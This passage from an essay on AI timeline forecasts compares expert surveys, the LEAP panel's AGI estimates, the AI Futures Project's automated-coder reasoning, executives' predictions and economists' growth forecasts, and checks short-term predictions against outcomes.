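The sample has two other problems that a higher response rate would not fix. Everyone in it had chosen a career in AI, and the review of forecasting methods warns that such people may be unusually optimistic about the field's prospects. They are also experts in building AI systems, which does not make them good forecasters. Grace and colleagues accept this and present the answers as educated guesses. The large effects of question wording are a stronger reason for caution than the response rate, because they would remain even if every researcher had replied.

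Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 the FAQ still described the results as "coming soon".

### An expert panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs ForecastBench, has surveyed a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025 so that it can eventually score the members' predictions. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

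In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would be recognised before 2100. Assuming it is, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

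The 2050 forecast assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition people often omit when they quote it. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and in that case a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the 80% and the 50% are medians that may come from different people.

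By this measure, the panel was more cautious than the researchers in 2023, even though its milestone was easier. The panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work and can cost several times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to do everything more cheaply than people. The wording may partly explain the difference, but the panel's mix of professions is unlikely to, since its computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry staff made similar forecasts in the first three rounds.

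### Predicting what the panel will say

The panellists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045, but expects colleagues to argue for five years about whether it has arrived, should therefore answer 2050. The institute uses such questions because nobody can score a forecast of AGI without some way of deciding whether it has arrived.

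Similar wording had already led the institute to misreport a forecast. Its first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality, but the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of that scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the two numbers can differ.

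Suppose a panellist thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress is not. A panellist who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress should then expect about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). A predicted share of 23% would imply that the panellist saw only a 4% chance of rapid progress. The published figure could therefore have been several times higher than the probability the experts believed.

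Some respondents probably answered the simpler question anyway, and at least one superforecaster has admitted doing so. The institute corrected its report, but nobody can now tell which question each person answered. The 2026 question about AGI is clearer because it asks for the probability of a single event, though the answers still depend on respondents' beliefs about the panel as well as about AI.

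*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also argues that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. In that scenario, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Because the survey offered no option for stagnation, respondents may have taken fast progress as the normal case. The objection to the survey's design is fair, although progress in software has since made the programming part of the slow scenario look modest.

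### Forecasts based on the speed of programming

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much earlier dates than the panel. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they started writing. They added specific details to make the possibilities easier to examine, knowing that this made the story less likely to come true. Many readers nevertheless took the title as the group's joint prediction.

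The AI Futures Project now forecasts several milestones separately. The first is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. The group expects machines that outperform people at everything to come later.

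A simplified version of Kokotajlo's later reasoning shows what such a date depends on. He estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He thinks this gain doubles every five months, and that the automated coder will arrive when programming is 20 times as fast as without AI, a gain of 1,900%. Reaching that takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-2026, the automated coder would arrive in the first half of 2028.

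The starting point is uncertain. Staff at Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast, but people are poor judges of their own speed. METR measured a gain of only 4% to 20%, though it suspected this was too low because programmers who relied heavily on AI were less willing to take part. If the true gain today is 20%, the same calculation gives 33 months instead of 21. Even a tenfold disagreement about the present would move the date by less than two years, because the assumed growth is so fast. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the doubling continuing at the same rate, and the data behind that rate cover less than a year.

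These dates also depend on companies developing AI as fast as the technology allows. A law or agreement that slowed development would make the dates too early even if the model were right.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks how Kokotajlo, Lifland and other well-known forecasters have revised their forecasts. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, but most of those who revised during 2025 moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

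FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their current forecast should already account for any reason to expect it. It is sensible to revise a forecast after new evidence, but when a whole group moves one way and then the other within two years, its members may be giving too much weight to the most recent models. They also read and partly defer to each other, so ten similar forecasts are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

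### What the heads of AI companies predicted

*Introducing LEAP* collects dated statements by the leaders of the largest AI companies.

| Speaker | Said in | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
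| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something one could reasonably call AGI, maybe in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |

Musk's date has passed, and his prediction was wrong on any broad reading. Almost a year later, the best models still could not do any of Epoch AI's everyday tasks to the standard it expects of its staff. Amodei's first prediction does not come due for another year. It already looks right for mathematics, and Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027. But "almost all things" is a much higher standard, and the results on office work and freelance projects suggest that a great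 deal would have to change in 2027 for AI to meet it.

Altman's prediction will be hard to score because he did not define AGI when he made it. OpenAI could claim it came true while a critic claimed, on the same evidence, that it had failed, as happened with Simon's prediction about music.

These executives have seen models that outsiders have not, which is a reason to listen to them. But they also raise billions of dollars from investors who want to hear that the technology will soon be able to do most work. Their disagreement is useful evidence too, because Hassabis gave a date several years later than Amodei's despite having similar access and incentives.

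### How the forecasts have done so far

Most of these dates are still in the future, but some shorter-term predictions can now be checked. In one survey, more than 400 people forecast AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI compared the median answers with what happened.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
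| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

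The forecasts of test scores were good, particularly given the very large rises. Forecasting was a little easier than it appears from the table, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 alone raised the FrontierMath score to 24%.

The revenue forecast was much less accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and actual revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. The forecasters expected fast progress but still underestimated how quickly customers would start paying for it.

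Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030. The group was about right on test scores for 2025, but accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-range date to trust. People who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it sooner, and someone can predict next year's scores perfectly and still think that high scores are a long way from doing a job. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* calls it a naive reading to infer from the group's accuracy that the world is roughly on track for HLMI by 2030.

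The expert panel has tended to underestimate short-term AI progress. In late 2025, AI systems did better on a set of hard programming problems than most panellists had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the survey of April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was more than four fifths of the way from the opening figure to the experts' year-end prediction.

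Predictions about mathematics were too cautious by decades. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers in 2023 thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did the first within three years and the second in November 2026, when Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude models to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Pagel describes. The researchers also got the order wrong, since they had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either.

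In 2025, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. If AI does so by then, a forecast of 81% will receive a Brier score of 0.04, one of 60% will receive 0.16 and one of 30% will receive 0.49, where lower is better.

But scoring forecasts early favours optimists, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled in 2026 only if the answer is yes. Forecasters who were too optimistic about other milestones won't lose points until those deadlines pass. The mathematical results show that most experts misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, but not that experts are too cautious about everything.

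The oldest survey can be tested more fairly because some of its forecast dates have arrived. In 2016, researchers expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, write a good school essay by 2026 and drive a lorry by 2027. Language models could translate and write essays at those levels slightly earlier than predicted. The lorry forecast is less certain, because although Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025, driving a few motorway routes is only part of a lorry driver's job. The same researchers expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but in 2023 researchers still expected this to happen in the future. AI has therefore progressed faster than the 2016 forecasts in work with words and symbols, but more slowly in manual work.

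### Extrapolating trends or looking to the past

Forecasters who expect early dates mostly extend recent trends. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordinary office work. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 judgements of AI's answers to over 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from US government descriptions of jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks.

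A success rate of 60% means 1.5 successes for every failure, and 70% means about 2.3, so the ratio rose 56% in 15 months. If it keeps growing at that pace, it will reach about 11 by the beginning of 2030, a success rate of 91% or 92%.

Mertens and colleagues counted an answer as a success if its quality was "minimally sufficient". An employer who wants excellent work, or who can't accept one failure in ten, would have to wait longer. They also found that AI was improving steadily across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This makes extrapolation more reasonable for the tasks they tested, though they tested only tasks that a language model could at least attempt.

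Other forecasters start from how long comparable developments took in the past. Forecasts can differ by centuries depending on the method. Grace and colleagues list several formal models of when AI will match people or transform the economy. One compares the computing power used to train AI with estimates based on the brain and evolution, and its median date is 2052. Another, based on how often ambitious research projects have succeeded, gives a date after 2100. A third, based on how many fundamental insights are still missing, gives a date after 3000.

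Over the past few years, extending trends has predicted AI test scores better than most alternatives. It is less useful for the question that matters most here, how much of a whole job AI can do, because nobody has measured that over a long period. For example, the panel's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, but expected another 20 years to pass before the panel recognised AGI. The trend can support the 2030 date, but the further 20 years come from a judgement about how different software tasks are from the rest of office work, which no trend line measures.

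In the 2026 survey, experts thought AI's impact by 2040 was most likely to resemble that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They gave this a 35% chance, and also gave a 35% chance to a larger impact, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. Superforecasters had raised their estimates more than experts had since the previous year.

### Capable machines and a slow economy

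For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, in the winter of 2025–26. They separated the question of what AI will be able to do from how it will affect the economy.

Respondents considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The average economist gave a 47% chance that the moderate scenario would be closest to what happens and a 14% chance that the rapid one would be. AI experts gave the two a combined 62%, compared with the economists' 61%, so economists were no more sceptical about the technology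 than the experts were.

Yet the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, slightly above most official forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, the median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%. In that scenario, 55% of adults would be working or looking for work by 2050, down from almost 63% in 2025. AI would account for about half of that fall, or ten million jobs.

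In written explanations summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the economists cite shortages of chips and energy, ageing populations, tasks where human labour remains the bottleneck, and the decades that passed between the spread of electricity or computers and the gains in productivity. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect growth of 3.5% two decades after machines have surpassed people at most tasks, because 20 years is long enough to build many power stations and robots.

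The economists were very unsure. In the rapid scenario, their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that differing views on what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the disagreement over long-run growth than differing views on how fast AI would improve.

Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other a 30% chance. Their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. Suppose two others agree on a 14% chance, but one thinks rapid progress would add nothing to growth and the other thinks it would add five points. Their forecasts differ by 0.7 points, and they would still disagree about growth if they knew exactly what machines will be able to do in 2030.
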